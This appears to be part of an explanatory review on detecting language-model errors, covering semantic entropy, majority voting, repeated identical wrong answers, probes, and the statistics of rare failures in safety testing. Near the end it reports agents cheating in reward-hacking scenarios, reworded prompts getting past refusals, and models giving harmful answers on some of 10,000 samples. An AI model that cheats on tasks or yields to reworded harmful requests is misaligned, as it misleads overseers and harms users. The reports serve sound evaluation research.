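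| Detector | How it works | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Spread of ten answers over meanings | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The model sees its sampled answers and rates one as true or false | 0.698 |
| Entropy over strings | Spread of ten answers over wordings | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

These scores count every wrong answer, including consistent errors, which the method isn't meant to detect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore treat them as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations, and argue that confabulations must be a large share of all errors. The argument is plausible, but they had no separate labels for confabulations, so they didn't measure the share directly.

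### How the method ranks in 2026

Later comparisons have been much less favourable. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Its 17 datasets also cover summaries, code, mathematical reasoning and tool use. For all four models, semantic entropy came last among the five detectors based on the model's probabilities. The table gives the average AUROC for some of the detectors.

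| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Word overlap between samples | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Perplexity (how improbable the answer's tokens were) | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Self-evaluation (the model judges its own answer) | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| MIND (a classifier trained on internal activations) | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

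Surprisingly, word overlap, which ignores meaning, did better than semantic entropy for every model. The tasks may partly explain this. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy scored 0.71 to 0.79, not far below the early results. On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, it scored 0.50 to 0.55, while word overlap scored 0.66 to 0.72. Two correct worked solutions can take different steps, so an entailment model may put them in different groups even when their final answers match. If every sample is in its own group, the count version gives the same value for every question, a failure that *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) also points out.

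The test also put semantic entropy at some disadvantage. Li and colleagues used five samples instead of ten, and they used a different entailment model because the usual one didn't run on their system. MIND and the other trained classifiers learned from labelled examples from the same datasets, and a company with a new kind of question would not have such examples. Farquhar and colleagues had found that their trained classifier did worse on unfamiliar datasets.

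Semantic entropy still gives a useful signal on short factual questions. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 for three open models on three datasets of such questions.

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, included a newer model, GPT-5.4, and found AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.62 on seven benchmarks. One reason is that many wrong answers had zero entropy because all the samples fell into one group. The share of wrong answers with zero entropy was 39% on the benchmark where it was lowest and 99% on a set of financial summaries. At 99%, AUROC cannot exceed 0.505, because a wrong answer with zero entropy can at best tie with a right one.

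But these zeros don't mean that the samples agreed. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers whose *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent meaning, were similar enough, rather than testing for entailment. Two answers that differ in a single digit can easily end up in the same group. On handwritten cheques, semantic entropy had an AUROC of exactly 0.500, while a measure that used the same similarities without forming groups reached 0.774. The samples must therefore have differed in ways that the grouping hid.

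### What disagreement can mean

A semantic entropy of 0.90 shows that a model gave answers with different meanings. It doesn't show why, and there are at least five possible reasons:

- The model lacks the knowledge and guesses.
- The question is ambiguous, and different samples answer different readings of it.
- The question has several acceptable answers, as when a user asks for the name of a French composer.
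- The model knows how to solve the problem but sometimes slips in a long chain of reasoning.
- The temperature is high enough to bring out answers that the model considers unlikely.

Semantic entropy separates differences in wording from differences in meaning, but it cannot distinguish these five causes, because any of them can produce groups of 6, 3 and 1.

Semantic entropy depends on the sampling temperature. If a model chooses between two one-word answers with different meanings, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1, the entropy is 0.33 nats. It falls to 0.07 at temperature 0.5 and rises to 0.56 at temperature 2, although the model's knowledge hasn't changed. A threshold chosen at one temperature is therefore unreliable at another. Kuhn and colleagues detected errors best on TriviaQA at temperature 0.5, where the samples were varied enough to show the model's uncertainty but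 still fairly accurate.

Even when the temperature is sensible and the question is clear, a model's answers can disagree about a fact it knows. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) looked for facts that three open models stated correctly whenever asked directly, then reworded the prompts until the models got some of them wrong. It calls such an error "hesitation" if the model is also uncertain. To check that the models had the knowledge, the researchers adjusted their internal activations towards correct answers. This removed up to 22% of the errors on facts the models seemed to know, but less than 8% of the errors on facts they didn't.

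#### Ambiguous questions and several right answers

Ambiguity can raise or lower semantic entropy. Pawar and colleagues give the example of a question about the size of a criminal jury, which varies by jurisdiction. The benchmark therefore accepts several numbers, including 6, 7, 12 and 15. Samples that give different numbers produce high entropy, even though each may be correct in some jurisdiction.

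A model can also interpret an ambiguous question the same way every time. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that uncertainty scores were lower for ambiguous questions than for questions the models got wrong, because the models picked one interpretation and answered with apparent confidence. Entropy can therefore be low even though the user may have meant something else. Questions with several valid answers instead raised the uncertainty scores of correct answers. The methods worked best when missing knowledge was the only source of uncertainty.

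One remedy is to measure ambiguity separately. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes error predictors that use both an uncertainty score and a signal of how ambiguous the question is. Adding the signal improved predictions for every model, dataset and uncertainty measure tested. But training the predictors requires questions already labelled as ambiguous or clear, and many subjects have no such labels.

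#### A dispute about terms

Researchers often divide uncertainty into *epistemic*, which comes from missing information, and *aleatoric*, which comes from randomness that more information would not remove. They disagree about which kind semantic entropy measures. Farquhar and colleagues say it detects errors caused by a lack of knowledge, although they don't separate the two kinds in their analysis. *Semantic Energy* (2025) argues it captures only aleatoric uncertainty, and *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) derives it mathematically as an aleatoric measure.

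Much of the disagreement arises because each side holds different things fixed. The mathematical derivation takes one trained model as given, so any remaining spread in its answers counts as randomness. Epistemic uncertainty would then appear as disagreement between different models that fit the training data equally well, which sampling from one model cannot reveal. But a model may spread its answers because its training data contained too little about the subject. Missing knowledge can therefore raise semantic entropy, even though semantic entropy doesn't measure missing knowledge as such. If training has instead left the model confidently wrong, the entropy is close to zero.

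### Grouping errors and graded similarity

Two-way entailment is often too strict. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some of the sampled answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the algorithm formed two groups and wrongly flagged a correct answer. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) describes the same problem with "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century", and proposes recording which answers imply which others instead of sorting them into separate groups.

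For short answers, Farquhar and colleagues sometimes used a looser test, which grouped two answers if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This would fix the BSkyB case, but the groups can then depend on the order of the answers. For example, "1998" is compatible with both "1 October 1998" and "5 March 1998", which contradict each other. All three answers join one group if "1998" comes first, but they form two groups if it comes last.

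Graded similarity avoids a yes-or-no decision. One such measure, *von Neumann entropy*, starts with a table of similarity scores, from 0 to 1, for every pair of answers. It divides each entry by the number of answers and computes the entropy of the table's eigenvalues, which summarise how many distinct directions the answers spread in. For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Identical answers give an entropy of 0, unrelated ones give 0.69, and answers with a similarity of 0.8 give 0.33.

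This was the measure that scored 0.774 on the cheques. On the financial summaries it scored 0.750 for GPT-5.4, compared with 0.492 for ordinary semantic entropy. But with GPT-4.1-mini it scored only 0.581 and 0.468 on the same two benchmarks, so graded similarity does not reliably solve the problem. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* also uses pairwise similarities and reports better detection than semantic entropy on nine datasets of questions, summaries and translations.

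### Rare meanings in small samples

A small set of samples can miss a meaning. If a model gives some answer 5% of the time, ten samples will miss it with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, and five samples will miss it with probability 77%. The count version therefore tends to underestimate the true entropy.

One correction uses the number of groups with a single member to estimate how many meanings the samples missed. If K groups appear in N samples and n₁ of them have one member, the estimated number of meanings is KN/(N − n₁). For groups of 6, 3 and 1, this gives 3 × 10/9, or about 3.3 instead of 3. But if all the samples fall into one group, the entropy and n₁ are both zero, and the correction leaves the estimate at 1. In Pawar and colleagues' tests with GPT-5.4, versions of semantic entropy with this kind of correction scored almost the same as the ordinary version.

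More samples help up to a point. Pawar and colleagues tried sample counts from 3 to 20, and ten gave the best average AUROC across their detectors and text datasets, although the best count varied by dataset.

Another approach is to make the samples more varied. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* proposes steering the model towards answers with different meanings, so that alternatives turn up sooner. Li, Dai and Li instead retrained models on many wordings of the same correct answers. They had found that Llama-3-8B gave ten identical responses for about 12% of its wrong answers on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. After retraining, models varied their wording on all questions, but the meaning varied mainly where they were wrong. AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA rose from 0.73 to 0.84. Retraining changes the model, so testers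 cannot use this method to assess an existing one.

### Long answers with many claims

A paragraph may contain one false date among ten true statements. Two paragraphs may cover different facts without contradicting each other, so comparing them whole would count them as disagreeing even when neither contains an error.

Farquhar and colleagues dealt with this by splitting the text into claims. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The biographies contained 150 claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, a language model wrote six questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers computed the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. They averaged the entropy over the six questions to get the claim's risk score.

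This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, and better than a version of P(True). Most of its mistakes came from the generated questions, which sometimes missed the point of the claim. The method also takes a lot of computation. With six questions per claim and three answers per question, checking one claim takes 18 extra answers, and checking a biography with seven claims takes 126.

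### Cost and prediction from internal activations

Even for short answers, sampling makes semantic entropy slow. In Li and colleagues' timings for OpenHalDet, scoring 100 examples took 444 seconds with semantic entropy and 4.5 seconds with perplexity, which uses only the original answer. Generating the five extra samples took nearly all of the 444 seconds. Word overlap, which needs the same samples but no entailment tests, took 435 seconds.

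*Semantic entropy probes*, which Jannik Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimate semantic entropy from one answer per question instead of several. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The developer first measures semantic entropy by sampling several answers to each of a set of training questions, then trains the probe to predict it from the activations for a single answer. The method requires access to the model's activations, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer to outside users.

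In OpenHalDet, a probe of this type beat semantic entropy on all four models, with an average AUROC between 0.62 and 0.78 depending on the model. But Li and colleagues trained it to predict whether answers were wrong, rather than how high their entropy was. The result is evidence that activations contain information about errors, but it doesn't show how well a probe can replace repeated sampling. A probe trained on entropy would also learn to give a low score to a wrong answer that the model repeats every time.

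## When a model repeats the same wrong answer

If a model gives the same answer ten times in a row, people naturally conclude that the answer is probably right. Majority voting and semantic entropy rely on this inference, as do systems that automatically accept an answer once enough samples or model judges agree. The inference rests on the assumption that sound reasoning leads to the same answer each time, while mistakes lead to different ones.

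The assumption holds best when errors are accidental and there are many ways to be wrong. In a long calculation, a slip at one step usually gives a different result from a slip at another. The assumption fails when a model has learned something false. A model trained on text that makes Sydney look like the capital of Australia may output "Sydney" in every sample, and drawing more samples from the same model can't correct the error.

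Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It always answers 60 of them correctly, always gives the same wrong answer to 15, and makes varied guesses on the other 25. Its samples agree on 75 questions, and 80% of those agreed answers are right. Taking more samples would not raise this figure. Now suppose someone makes the test harder by dropping 45 of the 60 questions that the model always gets right. The samples then agree on 30 questions, and half of the agreed answers are wrong, although the model hasn't changed. The chance that an agreed answer is right therefore depends on the questions as well as on the model.

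### Errors that survive fifteen samples

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a wrong answer a *self-consistent error* if the model repeats it every time. When a model's greedy answer to a question was wrong, they drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They counted the error as self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning by the two-way entailment test. This standard is demanding, since a model that gives a particular wrong answer 95% of the time would meet it in fewer than half of tests.

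One study counted self-consistent errors, where a model repeats the same wrong answer across samples, in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

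Tan and colleagues then tested error detectors on four models. They compared right answers with self-consistent errors in one test and with varying errors in another. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on varying errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones, slightly worse than chance. The table gives the range over all four models and both datasets.

| Detector | Varying errors | Self-consistent errors |
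|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True), where the model judges its own answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on the model's activations, trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The semantic entropy result is nearly true by definition. Tan and colleagues selected these errors because the samples agreed, so their entropy is near zero, as low as that of any right answer. The other rows are more informative because those detectors also did worse, though the definition didn't require it. This suggests that repeated errors closely resemble knowledge on other measures too.

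TruthfulQA is built around common misconceptions, so it should contain many errors of this kind. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on this benchmark with Qwen2-7B, and 0.55 to 0.60 across four models. A probe on Qwen2-7B's activations reached 0.94. But the researchers tested the probes on correct and incorrect answers supplied by the benchmark, not on answers the model wrote. Semantic entropy is normally computed from a question's sampled answers, so it may not be able to separate two supplied answers to the same question. The comparison may therefore exaggerate the probe's advantage.

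### How often agreed answers are wrong

Users most need to know how often answers are wrong when the samples agree. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured this with 265,000 samples collected by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course. The participants put questions from GPQA-Diamond and AIME to three sizes of GPT-4.1, taking 50 samples per question at temperature 1. Each question usually went to more than one participant.

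On GPQA-Diamond, the largest model, gpt-4.1, had at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases. Its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases (95% interval: 40% to 56%). The last column below follows from the other three.

| Model | Majority answer wrong, all cases | Cases with agreement of 80% or more | Wrong in those cases | Wrong in the other cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 60% | 50% | 50% | about 70% |
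| gpt-4.1-mini | 48% | 62% | 36% | about 68% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, told to reason step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% | about 62% |
| gpt-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% | about 65% |

When agreement was low, the majority answer was wrong about two thirds of the time for every model. The error rate at high agreement ranged from 28% to 50%, depending on the model and the prompt. For gpt-4.1, requiring 80% agreement lowered the error rate only from 52% to 48%.

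The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record which version of each model they used. Ding repeated part of the test with fixed versions, one prompt and 48 questions. gpt-4.1 again gave more consistent answers than gpt-4.1-mini, with average agreement of 89% against 82%, and both were right on 48% of the questions. In a smaller test of three Claude models, Opus 4.7 had the highest agreement, 94%, but 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20% for Sonnet 4.6.

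Many of the errors recurred. On 28% of the GPQA questions, every participant who tried gpt-4.1 got a wrong answer with high agreement. A few of these answers may be marked wrong only because of mistakes in the answer key. On one question, the key lists B, but gpt-4.1 and all three Claude models chose D.

### Agreement on a letter

Some of the agreement between samples on multiple-choice questions comes from a bias toward certain positions in the list of options. The options normally appear in the same order in all 50 samples, so a tendency to avoid the last option makes every sample less likely to choose the same answer.

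For each of 48 GPQA questions, Ding took 50 samples with the options in their original order and 50 with each of two random reorderings. The majority choice had the same content across the orderings on only 35% of questions for gpt-4.1-mini and 56% for gpt-4.1. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, regardless of which answer was there, compared with the 25% expected from an even spread.

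Accuracy also fell when the options moved, from 50% to 29% for gpt-4.1-mini and from 46% to 39% for gpt-4.1. A preference for certain letters can't easily explain the whole fall, because the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters in the original order. With only 48 questions, some of the fall may be chance. A tester can guard against position effects by shuffling the options before each sample, so that a preference for certain positions shows up as disagreement between samples.

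Position also affects answers outside multiple choice. Byerly (2024) reports in *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems* that when models work from long texts, voting over samples amplifies errors caused by position instead of averaging them out.

### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that the long working of reasoning models makes their mistakes less varied. The main comparison uses two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning can be switched on or off. Comparing each model with itself rules out size and training as explanations for the difference. Each Qwen3 model counts as two settings, and four other models bring the total to eight. Althoubi took eight samples per setting on each of 1,171 problems in mathematics,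 science and general knowledge, for a total of 74,944 samples.

Althoubi measured concentration with a *collision index*, the probability that two wrong answers to a problem, drawn at random from the samples, are the same. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the index is the sum over wrong answers of

nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

Suppose six of eight samples are wrong, and four of those give 12 while two give 15. The index is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1)/(6 × 5), or 0.47. It would be 1 if all six wrong answers matched and 0 if they were all different.

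Turning reasoning on raised the average index in all ten comparisons (two models on five benchmarks), by a median of 0.133. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the index rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on 500 mathematics problems and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA-Diamond. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the problems they still got wrong might have been ones with a more tempting wrong answer. Althoubi checked this by keeping only problems that a model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, by a median of 0.124. The evidence is mainly the consistent direction of the differences, since several of them could be due to chance and only two models were tested.

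More concentrated errors should make voting less useful, but reasoning also leaves fewer errors to correct. With reasoning, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. On the 500 mathematics problems, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of single-sample errors, whether or not the models used reasoning. On problems where fewer than half of the samples were right, voting picked the right answer 10% of the time with reasoning and 14% without, but this difference is too uncertain to show that reasoning makes voting less effective on such problems.

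### Voting that lowers accuracy on most problems

Majority voting can raise a model's average score while making it less likely to answer most individual problems correctly. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) sampled two small non-reasoning models at least 64 times on each of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions and compared one sample with a majority vote over 64.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
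|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Accuracy, vote over 64 samples | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Problems on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |

The averages rise because the gains, though fewer than the losses, are often larger. Voting lowered Qwen's score on individual problems by up to 47 points and raised it by up to 66.

The 56.6% share of problems harmed by voting mostly reflects Qwen's weakness on this benchmark. A vote over many samples returns the model's most likely answer. Qwen's vote was right about 37% of the time, so on the other 63% of problems the most likely answer was usually wrong. When a wrong answer is the most likely one, voting lowers the chance of a correct answer unless that chance was already zero. Users still have no reason to take one sample instead, since they can't tell beforehand which problems voting will harm.

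Agreement between samples did little to identify wrong answers. When at least 75% of Qwen's samples agreed, the majority answer was right 52.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% when 50% to 75% agreed and 33.9% when fewer did. Llama's majority answer was right 28.6% of the time in the highest-agreement group and slightly more often in the other two. Llama's accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so it had little knowledge that agreement could reveal.

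Althoubi proposes that concentrated errors explain these failures. Switching on a reasoning mode cannot explain them, though, because Bahuguna's models don't have one. Bahuguna leaves the cause open.

### Where agreement is informative

In all 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark that Ding examined, higher agreement correlated with more correct answers. The rank correlation, which is 0 for no relationship and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so wrong answers can vary more than on GPQA-Diamond, where each question has four options.

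Althoubi's results are stronger. For the Qwen3 models, agreement had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 on the 500 mathematics problems. On the other four benchmarks combined, it was 0.81 to 0.83 with reasoning on and 0.87 to 0.89 with reasoning off. The mathematics problems favour agreement because the models answered most of them correctly and the answers could be any number or expression.

On GPQA-Diamond alone, agreement scored only 0.61 to 0.80 across Althoubi's eight model settings, in line with the weak results from Ding and Bahuguna. Lucky guesses partly explain the low scores. Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% of the answers right. If each answer was either reliably correct or an even guess among four options, only 18% were reliably correct, and more than half of its correct answers were luck. Agreement scored 0.605 for this model, and Althoubi calculates that even an ideal signal could score no more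 than 0.735, because no signal based on the model's own output can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones.

A test with stronger models shows that agreement among answers can be informative even when it fails to reveal most errors. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from finance exams and financial reports, together with altered versions that reworded the question, reordered the options or added irrelevant text. Their consistency score therefore reflects both chance and changes to the prompt, while agreement among samples for one prompt reflects only chance.

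| Consistency | Cases | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 20,792 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 2,378 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 23,170 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

An inconsistent answer was nearly six times as likely to be wrong as a consistent one. Yet 60% of all errors were among the consistent answers, because there were many more of them. In 78% of these errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question. A company that reviewed only inconsistent answers would miss most of the errors, though it would cut the error rate among the answers it accepted from 8.7% to 5.8%.

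The gap between 5.8% here and Ding's 48% comes largely from how hard the questions are for the models. Benchmark builders who want to challenge current models leave out what those models reliably know, and, as Bahuguna notes, GPQA's wrong options are designed to be plausible. Ding's figure is therefore a warning about hard questions but would be a poor estimate of the error rate in ordinary use.

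Agreement can also reduce the number of samples needed. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once a consensus appears. It used an average of 19.8 samples per question instead of 50, with the same error rate. Bahuguna tried a rule that stops after eight samples if at least 75% agree and otherwise takes 64. For Qwen, accuracy stayed within 0.1 points of a full vote with 37% fewer samples. Stopping early can work even when agreement is a weak sign of correctness, because the rule only has to predict the result of the full vote.

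### Signals that could supplement agreement

#### A second model

A second model helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

Other comparisons found more overlap. Zhang and colleagues counted 159 cases that GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both got wrong with high consistency, against 45 expected if the models failed independently. Some of the excess must come from questions that are hard for any model. Ding avoided that problem by looking only at questions that both models missed. Of the 14 questions that gpt-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both missed, they chose the same wrong option on 10. Their general preferences for particular letters would predict about five matches.

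Ding's figures imply that when gpt-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same answer to these hard questions, the answer was wrong roughly 20% to 45% of the time, depending on the Claude model. The samples are small, but they suggest that using a second company's model removes some repeated errors but leaves many. Likewise, three model judges that share an error will approve the same wrong answer, so their agreement adds little evidence that it is correct. Tan and colleagues may have found low overlap partly because their questions were open-ended, which gives two models many more ways to be wrong.

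#### Internal activations

Tan and colleagues found that probes detected self-consistent errors better than the other methods they tested, and that adding a second model improved the probes further. Their *cross-model probe* runs the first model's answer through a second model and uses both models' activations. Its AUROC on these errors was 0.81 to 0.93 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, and 0.79 to 0.88 when they came from different ones.

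The main weakness of probes is that they transfer poorly to new kinds of question. Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on three other datasets, where the average AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66. Training on several datasets at once raised it to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models. Activations also offered little advantage on ordinary questions. On the same three datasets, Qwen2-7B's own judgement of an answer scored 0.93 to 0.95, about as well as a classifier based on its activations.

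#### Stated confidence and token probabilities

In Ding's test of gpt-4.1-mini on 50 GPQA questions, the model's stated confidence predicted correctness no better than agreement among its repeated answers. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but 50 questions are too few to show that these differences are real. On AIME, the model gave a readable confidence on only 3 of 50 questions. Its confidence on those averaged 92%, although most of its answers were wrong.

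The probability of the final answer token is no better for choosing between samples. Bahuguna measured it for Qwen2.5-7B and found that when a sample's answer differed from the majority's, the model typically still favoured that answer by odds of hundreds of millions to one. Bahuguna interprets this to mean that the written reasoning has settled the answer before the model produces the letter. Althoubi tried seven ways of giving more confident samples more weight in the vote, each on eight model settings and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote, and weighting left the winner unchanged 98.5% of the time.

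The reasoning itself provides a more promising signal. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning partway through and had the model write the rest again. Correct samples returned to their original answer more often than wrong ones. Bahuguna reports that the difference appeared in all 20 of their combinations of model and benchmark, with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.80 for telling right samples from wrong ones on the same problem.

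#### Checks from outside the model

Bahuguna concludes that improving answer selection probably requires information from outside the model's own samples, such as a separately trained verifier, but did not test one. Running a program, checking a proof, or comparing a factual claim with a reliable source can expose an error no matter how often the model repeats it.

A model's review of its own work is a much weaker check. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models produce something with a stated property, such as being a valid example of a concept, and then judge whether it had that property. They compared the results with how often each model repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. Models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of the mistakes, even after accounting for their scores on a medical exam. The pattern held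 only between models, since within one model, self-agreement on a medical concept did not predict mistakes about it. With only ten models, some other difference between them could explain the pattern, such as a general tendency to approve whatever they are shown.

When two samples give conflicting answers to a question with one right answer, at least one must be wrong, so disagreement is direct evidence that the model's answer is unstable. Agreement does not prove that the model knows the answer, because matching samples may all be wrong. Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring the error rate among consistent answers on a small labelled set before relying on them in a new field. With 200 such answers and an error rate near 6%, the standard error would be about 1.7 points, small enough to distinguish a situation like theirs from one like Ding's.

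## Repeated sampling in safety tests

A majority vote discards the answers that a model gives only rarely, which in a safety test are often the ones that matter most. A mathematics tutor that gets one sum in a thousand wrong is still useful, but if a chatbot gives one user in a thousand instructions for making a poison, the 999 harmless replies don't make up for it. Developers test a model on thousands of prompts and the public then sends it millions, so failures too rare to appear in the test can still appear in use.

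### The arithmetic of rare failures

If a model fails on a prompt with probability p each time, independently, the chance of at least one failure in n samples is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 1%, a single sample reveals the failure 1% of the time, and 100 samples reveal it 63% of the time. A tester needs 299 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it.

The same formula shows how high the failure rate could still be after a test finds no failures. If 300 independent trials produce none, solving (1 − p)^300 = 0.05 gives p = 0.99%, the failure rate at which that result would have a 5% chance. A rate of about 1% is therefore still possible at 95% confidence. For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the upper limit after n trials without a failure is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

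In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) multiplies a given rate by the number of uses to find what it means in practice.

| Failure rate | Chance that 100 samples show a failure | Clean trials needed to rule out this rate | Expected failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | about 300 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 10% | about 3,000 | 1,000 |
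| 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 | 100 |
| 0.0001% | 0.01% | about 3 million | 1 |

The expected number of failures doesn't depend on whether failures are independent, though Broadwater lists independence among its assumptions. If failures come in clusters, the count varies more from one set of a million uses to the next, but the average stays the same. The rule of three does require independent trials, and it is easy to misapply when a test repeats its prompts.

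A tester can get 300 clean trials by trying 300 prompts once each, one prompt 300 times, or 30 prompts ten times each. If the 300 prompts are drawn at random from a pool, the upper limit on the pool's average failure rate is about 1% at 95% confidence. Trying one prompt 300 times gives the same limit, but only for that prompt. With 30 randomly drawn prompts, the limit for the pool could be as high as 9.5%, because if every prompt either always fails or never fails, ten samples of it count as one trial.

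Testing more prompts therefore estimates the average failure rate more precisely than sampling each prompt more times, but only repeated sampling shows how the failures are distributed across prompts.

### A few bad prompts or many slightly risky ones

Two models with the same failure rate may need different remedies. In the earlier example, one model always complied with the same one of 100 prompts, and the other complied with every prompt 1% of the time. The developer of the first model can retrain it or block that prompt. Fixing one prompt for the second model would remove only 1% of its failures, so its developer needs a safeguard that covers every reply, such as an output filter, or training that lowers the failure rate on all prompts.

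*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines three measures based on a prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a fresh sample shows the unwanted behaviour. The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the prompts. The *behaviour frequency* is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. The *aggregate risk* is the chance that the unwanted behaviour appears at least once when the model answers each prompt once.

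| Measure, over 100 prompts | One prompt always fails | Every prompt fails 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per sample | 1% | 1% |
| Prompts with a failure in 10 samples | 1% | 10% on average |
| Prompts with a failure in 100 samples | 1% | 63% on average |
| Worst-query risk | 100% | 1% |
| Behaviour frequency, threshold 50% | 1% | 0% |
| Aggregate risk | 100% | 63% |

The rate per prompt depends on how many samples the tester took, so it means little without that number. Broadwater gave four models 90 prompts from 18 risk categories at temperature 0. For every model, the share of prompts with no failures was lower with 100 samples per prompt than with three. Some of the drop is automatic, since extra samples can only add failures to a prompt's record.

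Rates per prompt and per sample can also differ when the wording varies. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) reports that two older models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, refused more than 94% of reworded prompts, but about a third of the original prompts had at least one rewording that got past the refusal. Because the wording changed each time, this figure reflects both sensitivity to phrasing and chance.

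Tests of agents add another unit, the scenario, a situation that the tester builds and the agent may go through several times. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, defines its reward-hacking score as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%, which is an average rate per run. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, wrongly describes it as the share of scenarios in which the agent cheated, but a single scenario out of 25 is already 4%. An agent could score 0.8% by cheating in one run out of five in a single scenario and never in the other 24, or by cheating in 0.8% of runs in every scenario.

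### The worst of many samples

A *worst-of-k* measure counts a prompt as failed if any of its k samples fails. It is pass@k with harmful answers in place of correct ones. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied it with a very large k in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, taking one greedy answer to each and then 10,000 samples at temperature 1. A separate model judged whether each answer was harmful.

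| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
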